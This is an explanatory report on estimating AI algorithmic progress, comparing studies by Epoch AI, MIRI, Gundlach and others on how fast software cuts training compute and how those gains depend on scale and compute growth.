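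At the central rate, software would have cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. The researchers did not see a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in the data, so the total is an extrapolation. They also warned that developers had improved their software and increased their compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Based on updated data, Epoch AI now gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the central estimate still at 3. The economist Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed the numbers little.

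### Larger budgets and better software

Whitfill's more serious objection is that the equation assumes every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. In reality, some are ahead, and each decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the result in either direction.

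The fit calculates *q_D* indirectly, by estimating how much the loss falls each year among models with equal data and dividing that by *β*, the effect of adding data. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best software, their models do well for both reasons, but an analyst who can see only the data will attribute the whole effect to data. The estimate of *β* is then too high, and software progress looks slower than it was.

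Conversely, a laboratory with excellent methods may stop at a moderate amount of data because its model already beats the competition, while a rival with worse methods uses far more to try to catch up. An analyst would then see little benefit from large datasets, underestimate *β*, and therefore overestimate the speed of software progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and assuming a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

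The available evidence suggests that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overestimated how fast software reduces compute needs. Experiments that keep the software fixed put *β* at about 0.37, while their fit put it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means that they overstated the growth rate ninefold. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be 72 months instead of 8, and software would save only about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons, and the original researchers attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. He recommends experiments that vary software and compute separately, as later ablation and scaling studies have done.

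### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting encyclopedia text is a poor measure of what people now use language models for, but most newer benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that each score follows

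**score = σ(s × (C − D))**

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on the benchmarks of both. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

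A second equation relates capability to training compute, *F*:

**C = k × ln F + b**

Here *F* is the compute used, *k* is the capability gained for each unit increase in ln *F*, and *b* is the quality of the software. Estimating *k* requires models that used the same software but different amounts of compute. The data included three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each, and their average *k* was 0.168. With *b* then calculated for every model, it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. This means ln *F* can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year without reducing capability, so the required compute falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

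The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models and sits inside an exponent, so a small change in it has a large effect. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also made an estimate using every model with a known compute figure, which raised *k* to 0.22 and lowered the rate to 2.7 times a year for models at the capability frontier. They expected this estimate to be too low because, as Whitfill describes, later models have both more compute and better software. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20 times a year. The same scores thus support central estimates from 2.7 to 20 times a year, depending on how the analyst separates the effects of compute and software.

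### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

A simpler approach avoids *k*. For a chosen score, the analyst lists the models that reached it, in order of release, and keeps only those that used less training compute than any before them. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their compute over time gives the yearly rate. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks.

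The result is a rate of *catch-up*, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. In an invented dataset that illustrates the calculation, all four models reach a score of 50.

| Model | Months after model A | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Sets a new low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | yes, as the first |
| B | 6 | 5 | yes |
| C | 9 | 8 | no, B used less |
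| D | 12 | 2 | yes |

The line through A, B and D falls by a factor of 5 a year. Suppose the analyst then finds another model, released three months before A, whose developer made up for weak methods by using 50 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding it makes the line start much higher and doubles the fitted rate to a factor of about 10 a year, although nobody has improved any software. If the added model instead came out three months after D and used surprisingly little compute, 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rate would be a factor of about 16 a year.

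Real data contain more extreme cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating those two models as a trend would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹² times a year, or about 240 million. Epoch AI notes that one of the score levels in Scher's results gave a gain of 30,000 times a year.

MIRI reports two summaries of the lines for different score levels. The median, which an extreme line can hardly affect, is 16× a year. An average using Scher's subjective weights is about 60×. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which a critic regarded as inefficient, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. His overall estimate for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

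Ho, Denain and colleagues had also drawn lines of this kind to check their main result. They found rates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10, and considered the method unreliable. The medians of 10 and 16 are reasonably close, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because both analyses cover similar models and use much the same compute estimates.

### What the compute figures leave out

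Language models go through *pre-training*, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text, and then *post-training*, in which developers teach them to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Public compute figures mostly cover pre-training. The 2024 language-model study also excluded the benefits of post-training, so its estimate of software progress is too low for finished products. The two 2025 studies use scores from finished models, which include some of the benefits of post-training, but usually omit its compute. This makes software progress look faster than it is.

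Scher thinks that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his data. If so, leaving it out hardly matters, but it will matter more as developers use more compute for post-training. According to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model. Public data is too sparse to estimate a yearly rate for post-training alone. Rough calculations by Davidson and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, put the compute-equivalent gain from individual techniques at a factor of 5 to 30, but they do not show how often developers find new techniques.

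*Distillation* raises a similar accounting problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and usually counts only the student's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A company that can use an existing teacher does save this compute. But a laboratory building the most capable model yet has no better model to learn from, so it cannot use distillation in the same way to get past the frontier.

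Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimate only from a factor of 6 per year to a factor of 5, so distillation does not seem to explain their result. But the check is incomplete because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests. If newer models have had more of this tuning, part of their apparent efficiency will not carry over to real work. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that major laboratories advertise with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the advertised ones, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, it corresponds to a factor of only about 2 in compute at the study's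 average *k*, and it would affect the yearly rate only to the extent that tuning increased during the period.

That is somewhat reassuring about the choice of benchmarks, but all benchmarks may favour skills that are easy to test. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter treats this as a reason to be slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, but gives no number.

### Better data or better algorithms

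None of these methods can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Algorithmic progress, as defined here, includes both, so a forecaster who needs only the total doesn't have to separate them. The distinction matters for costs, because better data can be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion. If a developer cuts its compute bill by 90% by buying better data, the total cost of the project falls by less than 90%.

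In the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model, participants try to reach a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They all use the same training text and a model with no more than 124 million active weights, so the gains don't come from new data. Hans Gundlach analysed the records in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* and found that the compute needed had fallen about thirtyfold. He treats this as the progress since GPT-2 in 2019, which gives a factor of 1.6 a year.

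That number depends heavily on the period chosen. The competition began only in 2024, and a thirtyfold gain spread over two years would be more than 5 times a year. Seven years makes more sense for a long-run rate because the starting program was modelled on GPT-2, but 1.6 is therefore approximate. Some winning tricks also work only at this scale or on this test. Still, Gundlach's experiments with older and newer algorithms gave almost the same rate for models of about this size, 1.58 times a year from 2012 to 2023.

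When Gundlach added the gains from better training text and better use of it, the total gain rose from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or from 1.6 to roughly 2.2 times a year. The higher rate is fairly close to the 2.7 times a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found with a completely different method. Both of Gundlach's rates are well above the 12% a year implied by Whitfill's ninefold correction, so the correction is probably too large, even if the bias exists.

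Gundlach thinks the data gain came more from how developers used text than from the text itself. GPT-2's developers repeated the same text and probably trained on too little text for the size of their models. The gain also depends on the test. Karpathy's replications used a collection of educational web pages, which may suit his sentence-completion test better than it suits language tasks in general.

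*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives an even lower estimate for algorithms alone. Byrnes thinks core improvements since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. As a check, he divides the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for programs that run better on the chips, and 8 for data. His estimate is an informed guess, and he says he has never trained a language model, but it shows that a large fall in cost does not require fast progress in algorithms.

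Byrnes also warns against double counting. If a developer adapts its software to a new chip that calculates with shorter numbers, it may call the saving a software improvement, but Epoch AI's chip-price series already includes the chip's extra speed at low precision. A forecaster who multiplies that price trend by the developer's figure counts the gain twice. Measuring the software rate in FLOP mostly avoids this, since using fewer bits per operation does not reduce the number of operations.

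### Choosing a rate

In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led both of the language-model studies, estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that software progress cuts the training compute a capability needs by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His estimate counts all training compute, including post-training. He described the evidence as poor and called the figure a personal guess. As of late September 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress included no newer overall estimate.

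| Estimate | What stays the same | Period | Yearly factor (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on ImageNet | decade to 2022 | 2.5 (1.4–8) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Gundlach | loss, training text and model size | 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | capability index, at the frontier | 2023–2025 | 6 (1–50) |
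| MIRI | index score, cheapest model so far | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60; overall guess 20 (2–200) |
| Epoch AI newsletter | capability, counting all training compute | judgement in 2026 | 10 (2–50) |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Gundlach's estimate of 1.6 leaves out data, post-training and any gain that appears only in larger models. The 2024 language-model study includes data but leaves out post-training. MIRI's estimate includes all of these plus distillation, and it covers only the recent years in which reasoning models arrived. A forecaster should therefore not average these numbers.

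Researchers still disagree even when they are trying to measure the same thing. The index study's variants run from 2.7 to 20, and nobody knows the size of Whitfill's bias. Ho's estimate of a factor of 10 a year is also hard to reconcile with what developers have visibly changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Ho raises this problem himself and thinks better data and scale-dependent gains could explain much of it, though he isn't sure the numbers add up. He also cites evidence for fast progress: gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, did much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with about the same training compute. He calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from that comparison.

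The right rate depends on who will train the model and what they can build on.

The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting **when others can match an existing capability**, since followers can use published methods and learn from a stronger model's outputs. A reasonable central estimate for the next year or two is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year. If the smallest training run that achieves some capability today takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for next year is 10²⁴, with a range from 5 × 10²⁴ down to 2 × 10²³. A regulator worried that a dangerous capability will spread sooner than forecast should also test MIRI's factor of 20 and the upper end of its interval.

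A developer **training from scratch on public text**, without a stronger model to learn from, should expect smaller gains. A factor of 2 to 3 a year fits both Gundlach's total including data and the 2024 study. If the data and model size are also fixed, as for a hospital training a small model on its own records, a factor of 1.6 a year is a better starting point, though the speedrun result may not carry over to medical text.

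The capability-index study comes closest to measuring what a frontier laboratory gets from its compute, because it follows the frontier and leaves out known distilled models. In several of its variants, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year. A forecaster can use this rate to convert a planned training run into effective compute, but doesn't need it to forecast the run's cost.

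All the estimates above 3 a year rest on about three years of data or on personal judgement, so they should not set the rate for a ten-year forecast. Even over three years, Ho's interval of 2 to 50 a year compounds to a factor of anywhere from 8 to 125,000. The lower rates are based on longer records, so a forecaster who needs a number for the 2030s should start from 1.6 to 3 a year and treat faster progress as a separate scenario.

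## Testing whether software gains depend on the amount of compute

A single yearly rate can't describe software progress when the gains depend on the amount of compute, as they do when a new method improves faster with added compute than the old one. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so some of what analysts have measured as software progress over time may be an effect of larger runs.

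### Deriving the gain from two loss curves

When developers train one design at many sizes, the loss usually falls with compute along a power law. Suppose an old and a new method follow these two curves:

**L_old = E + P × C^(−a)**

**L_new = E + Q × C^(−b)**

*C* is training compute and *E* is the loss that no model can remove. *P* and *Q* set the size of the removable loss, and the exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

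Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, *f(C)*. If the old method reaches some loss with compute *C*, the new method reaches it with *C ÷ f(C)*. Setting the two losses equal gives P × C^(−a) = Q × (C ÷ f)^(−b), and solving for *f* gives

**f(C) = (P ÷ Q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)**

If the exponents are equal, *C* cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gain grows with *C*. If *b* is smaller, the gain shrinks as *C* grows, and a method that does well in a small test may be a poor choice for a large run.

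Two curves with different exponents cross at one budget, the *tie budget* C₀, where both methods do equally well and *f* equals 1. Measuring compute relative to C₀ simplifies the formula to

**f(C) = (C ÷ C₀)^(1 − a/b)**

For example, if *a* is 0.06 and *b* is 0.10, then f(C) = (C ÷ C₀)^0.4.

| Old method's compute | f(C) | Compute the new method needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ ÷ 100 | 0.16 | 6.3 times as much |
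| C₀ | 1 | the same |
| 100 × C₀ | 6.3 | about a sixth |
| 10,000 × C₀ | about 40 | about a fortieth |

A researcher who tried the new method only at a hundredth of C₀ would reject it.

In these formulas *C* is the old method's compute, but forecasters more often know how much compute the new method will get. If that amount is *B*, the gain is (B ÷ C₀)^(b/a − 1), which in this example is (B ÷ C₀)^0.67. A new model trained with 100 × C₀ matches an old one trained with about 2,150 × C₀, a gain of 21.5. The gain is only 6.3 when the old model is the one trained with 100 × C₀, so forecasters should state which method's compute a quoted gain refers to.

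### How cheaper hardware can make software obsolete

Suppose a company's training budget buys a hundredth of C₀ today. The company uses the old method because it is better at that scale. If price-performance improves 1.5 times a year and the company never spends more, the same money will buy C₀ after a little over 11 years, and from then on the new method is better. If the company also raises its spending so that its compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches C₀ in 3.3 years. Neither case requires a new invention, because the new method was available from the start.

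Cheaper hardware alone can therefore make software obsolete. A hardware-only forecast for this company could be right about every chip price and still describe a method that the company will have dropped because of those prices. A forecaster also can't simply multiply a hardware rate by an independent software rate, because the software gain depends on the compute budget, which depends partly on the price of hardware.

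This affects forecasts for a fixed capability differently from forecasts for the frontier system. A fixed capability needs a fixed amount of compute, *C*, under the old method, so switching to the new method gives a single saving, *f(C)*, which does not grow each year. The saving is larger for more demanding capabilities. For the frontier system, compute budgets keep rising, and the gain over the old method rises with them.

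### Small changes and two large ones

Hans Gundlach, who also analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, worked with colleagues to find out which inventions could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for language models. They started with ablations, experiments that swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million weights and a target loss of 5.3.

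No single component made a large difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Changing how the model rescales numbers between layers gave 1.87. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting the weights during training, gave a gain of 1.67 over an older rule. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

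The combined gains were also smaller than the separate estimates implied. Multiplying those estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but the modern Transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. From an early Transformer to a modern one, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The researchers suspect that a model's parts work best with each other, so an old part does more harm in a modern design than it did in its original one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T.

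*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives another example of the same problem. In training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and newer model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives about 44, but the joint gain over the six years was only about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year. A forecaster who multiplies published gains to estimate the rate of software progress will probably overestimate it.

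Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold total gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only some of a model's weights for each token. They then tested whether the missing gains appear at larger scales.

**From LSTMs to Transformers.** The experiments compared LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, with the learning rate tuned for each design across sizes. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. An early Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the increase in the exponent came from the new architecture rather than later refinements.

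The published exponents and coefficients imply that the two architectures would tie at a budget of roughly 10¹³ FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed performs in about five milliseconds. This figure is only indicative because it is far below the fitted range, but it suggests that the Transformer was better at any budget a developer would consider. Growing budgets mattered in this case because they widened the Transformer's lead.

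**From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling.** A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do both. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that used most of the extra compute to make the model larger. With 100 times more compute, the model would have about 29 times more weights but train on only 3.5 times more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and text should grow equally, by about 10 times each for the same increase in compute. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after one of their models.

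Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla loss formula is correct and calculate the gain from how much compute a developer wastes by following the older Kaplan rule. The gain does not follow a simple power law. By their formula, the two rules are about equal at 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. This assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

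At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gains are:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| All scale-independent changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total gain of 3,360 times is equivalent to 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. The other estimate, 22,000 times, is 6.5 times as large. Better data, many small inventions or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

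These gains are calculated at the newer model's compute budget. On the published curves, the gain is about 1,400 for an early Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, close to the paper's figure of 1,309 for the first two changes together. If the LSTM were trained with that budget instead, the gain would be only about 230.

The headline figure has changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the total as 6,930. Commentators who used the November 2025 version quote more than 20,000, partly because they extended the estimate to the larger budgets of 2025. To interpret either number, a forecaster needs to know which version and budget it refers to.

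At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated software gain over the whole period is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in a decade. Hardware may have mattered more than software for very small models.

### The same history measured from different baselines

When gains depend on scale, the rate of software progress also depends on which older method the analyst compares against. Suppose a laboratory in the toy example adopts the new method and then changes only its budget, which grows fourfold a year. Its gain over the old method rises by a factor of 4^0.67, or about 2.5, every year, but it has no gain over the method it used last year because it is still using that method.

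Gundlach and colleagues describe a realistic version, in which developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with growing budgets. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use all their weights for every token.

The 63% is a correct measurement, but it has little bearing on the decisions of a company that already uses Transformers. Such a company should measure progress against its current method. Otherwise it might postpone a training run for a year to wait for a saving it already gained when it stopped using LSTMs.

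The choice of baseline can also lead to double counting. A modern Transformer's loss curve already includes the benefit of its steeper slope. A forecaster counts that benefit twice by using the curve to predict what a larger run will achieve and then multiplying the compute by a rate measured against LSTMs.

### The extrapolation and what it leaves out

The largest models in the experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusion is about budgets of 10²². Epoch AI objects in its newsletter that this extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might itself change over that range. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, so a larger laboratory could easily repeat them at a more useful scale.

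To test how much their results depend on the scaling exponents, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the 22,000 they set out to explain. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the finding that their share is large is more robust than the estimate of the total.

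Poor tuning can produce a false difference in slopes. One example is a recent disagreement about optimizers, the rules for adjusting weights during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared newer optimizers with AdamW and found gains of at most 1.4x, which for the best group fell to 1.1x in a model with 1.2 billion weights. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reported that the gains hold up if researchers adjust the training settings properly as the model grows. Better settings might also make the LSTM's curve steeper and its gap with the Transformer smaller, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

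A team choosing between two methods should therefore tune both at every size and train them at several budgets spanning at least two orders of magnitude. It should then fit curves to all but the largest runs and check whether the curves predict those runs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) did this for mixture-of-experts models. It fitted a formula to designs with gains below 6 and found that the formula also predicted the larger gains it had held back. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts (sub-networks) on each token, the formula gives a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the gain grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2, so they may have underestimated how much recent software depends on scale.

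The experiments also leave out post-training and rely on published estimates for data. Post-training may be even more scale-dependent, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its successes and a weak model has few of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence. The benefit of better data may instead shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model can also learn from mediocre text and needs far more text overall. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than a theory in which efficiency rises with compute.

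Two studies of published models seem to contradict Gundlach and colleagues. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the exponents changed over time. The estimated changes were tiny, and a version in which these changes were the only form of progress predicted new models about as badly as a version with no progress at all. This is weak evidence against scale dependence, because the effects of compute and software are hard to separate in their data.

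*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) seems harder to reconcile with the idea that large developers gain most from better software. It found that compute at the frontier grew by nearly 5,000 times while algorithmic improvements shared across developers contributed only a factor of 7.5, yet the compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. But the two papers measure different things. The 8,000-fold reduction includes techniques specific to one developer or model, and it is based on benchmark scores, which can rise through better data or distillation from a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the same text and compared losses. Small developers may therefore have gained little from new architectures while benefiting greatly from data and from other developers' large models.

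There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, at least within the range of the experiments. This plausibly explains a large part of the historical gain. But nobody has shown that today's improvements, which come largely from data and post-training, also give larger gains at higher compute.

### When better software has to wait for compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress. The answer depends partly on whether better algorithms help when compute stays the same. An appendix compares two simple models, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute and *C* now stands for capability. The usual model is

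**C = A × T**

Here doubling *A* doubles capability at any level of compute. The alternative is an extreme case of scale dependence:

**C = min(A, T) × T**

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose *A* is 100 and *T* is 10. The first model gives a capability of 1,000 and the second gives 100. Doubling *A* to 200 raises capability to 2,000 in the first model but leaves it at 100 in the second. Doubling *T* to 20 instead also raises capability to 2,000 in the first model, but in the second it rises fourfold to 400, because the extra compute also allows more of the algorithmic progress to be used. If compute stops growing in the second model, capability cannot exceed *T*², however good the algorithms become.

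Cunningham and colleagues state that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the first model is wrong. This is too strong for an extrapolation from such small runs, and the main text of the same paper describes the finding only as evidence. The second model is a limiting case, and nobody has estimated how close reality comes to it.

The appendix offers another explanation for the historical pattern, which economists call *directed technical change*. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning larger runs and had no reason to look for anything else. They could hardly have tested methods that needed more compute than anyone had. If compute became permanently scarce, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Software progress would then slow when compute stopped growing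 but might recover as researchers changed what they looked for.

Past data can't distinguish a technical limit from a choice of research direction, because developers' budgets grew throughout the period. The two explanations give different forecasts if compute grows slowly in the future.

### Adjusting a forecast when compute growth slows

A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should not keep the old software rate unchanged, but shouldn't set it to zero either.

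The 88% from Gundlach and colleagues overstates how much software progress would disappear without compute growth. The Transformer beats the LSTM at small budgets too, so part of its gain does not depend on that growth. Forethought provides a better comparison, based on the older version of the paper. The efficiency gain was 21,400-fold with growing budgets and 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, so about half the gain remained on a logarithmic scale. The time for efficiency to double rose from about 7 months to about 13.

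This suggests a simple adjustment. Let *r* be the yearly software factor while compute grows at its historical 4.1 times a year, *h* the new growth factor for compute, and *s* the share of the logarithmic gain that depends on compute growth. The adjusted yearly factor is

**r^(1 − s + s × ln h ÷ ln 4.1)**

With *r* at 3, it gives these results:

| Yearly growth in compute | No gain depends on it (s = 0) | Half does (s = 0.5) | All does (s = 1) |
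|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 times | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| None | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |

After five years without compute growth, the total software gain would be 243-fold in the first column, about 16-fold in the second and 1 (no improvement) in the third. The middle column is a reasonable central estimate, and the outer two give the range. The central estimate could still be too high, because most of the 155-fold gain at constant compute came from the Transformer, and nobody can predict when another invention of that size will arrive. Slower compute growth could also make such an invention harder to find, since researchers would have fewer chances to test ideas at the scale where those ideas work. But better data and post-training might keep the rate up, and Forethought notes that methods suited to today's much larger budgets may be more plentiful than those of the past.

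The adjustment applies to the frontier, where progress depends on growing budgets. For a capability that already exists, the forecaster should instead use a rate measured at about that level of capability, because the capability's *C* is fixed and growing budgets elsewhere do not increase the saving from known methods. For small models trained from scratch, the rate of 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han found is a suitable starting point, and it already includes gains from better data.

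Forecasters should also wait to lower *h*, the growth rate of training runs, until they expect the runs themselves to grow more slowly. Developers with large computing clusters can keep increasing the size of individual runs for a while by shifting chips from other work, so training compute may continue to grow after the supply of chips has slowed.

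## Estimating how much more compute new methods use

In the running example, training compute grew 4 times a year, and the adjustment for slower growth used a historical rate of 4.1. Both rates describe training, so they are of little use in budgeting for the use of AI. Newer methods have increased the compute used per task even as the price per token fell. A forecaster therefore needs separate growth rates for the compute used in training runs, by a company in total, and per finished task.

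### The largest models and the best ones

The measured growth of training compute depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes both small but influential systems and very large ones, shows growth of about 4 times a year from 2010 to 2024. Compute for the largest runs has grown about 5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Compute for the best-performing models grew far more slowly. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55 times a year. At 5 times a year, compute would have grown about 56-fold over the same period.

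The gap exists because a large training run does not guarantee a good model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than 3 times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat rivals' best models on benchmarks. A forecaster who applies the growth rate for the largest runs to the frontier system can therefore make a large error, since over ten years, growth of 1.55 times a year compounds to about 80-fold and growth of 5 times a year to almost 10 million-fold.

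GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Until then, each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute. Epoch AI attributes the drop to developers shifting their effort from pre-training to post-training. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which let a small amount of post-training compute improve models far more than before.

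Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning techniques improve performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training as before. The factor of 10 is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

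OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a large model takes longer and needs more compute for experiments, and good practice tasks take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI's account is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits OpenAI's spending. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less.

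A forecast of a laboratory's costs based on its final training runs would have got even the direction wrong here. It would also leave out experiments, which Epoch AI found from press reports used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

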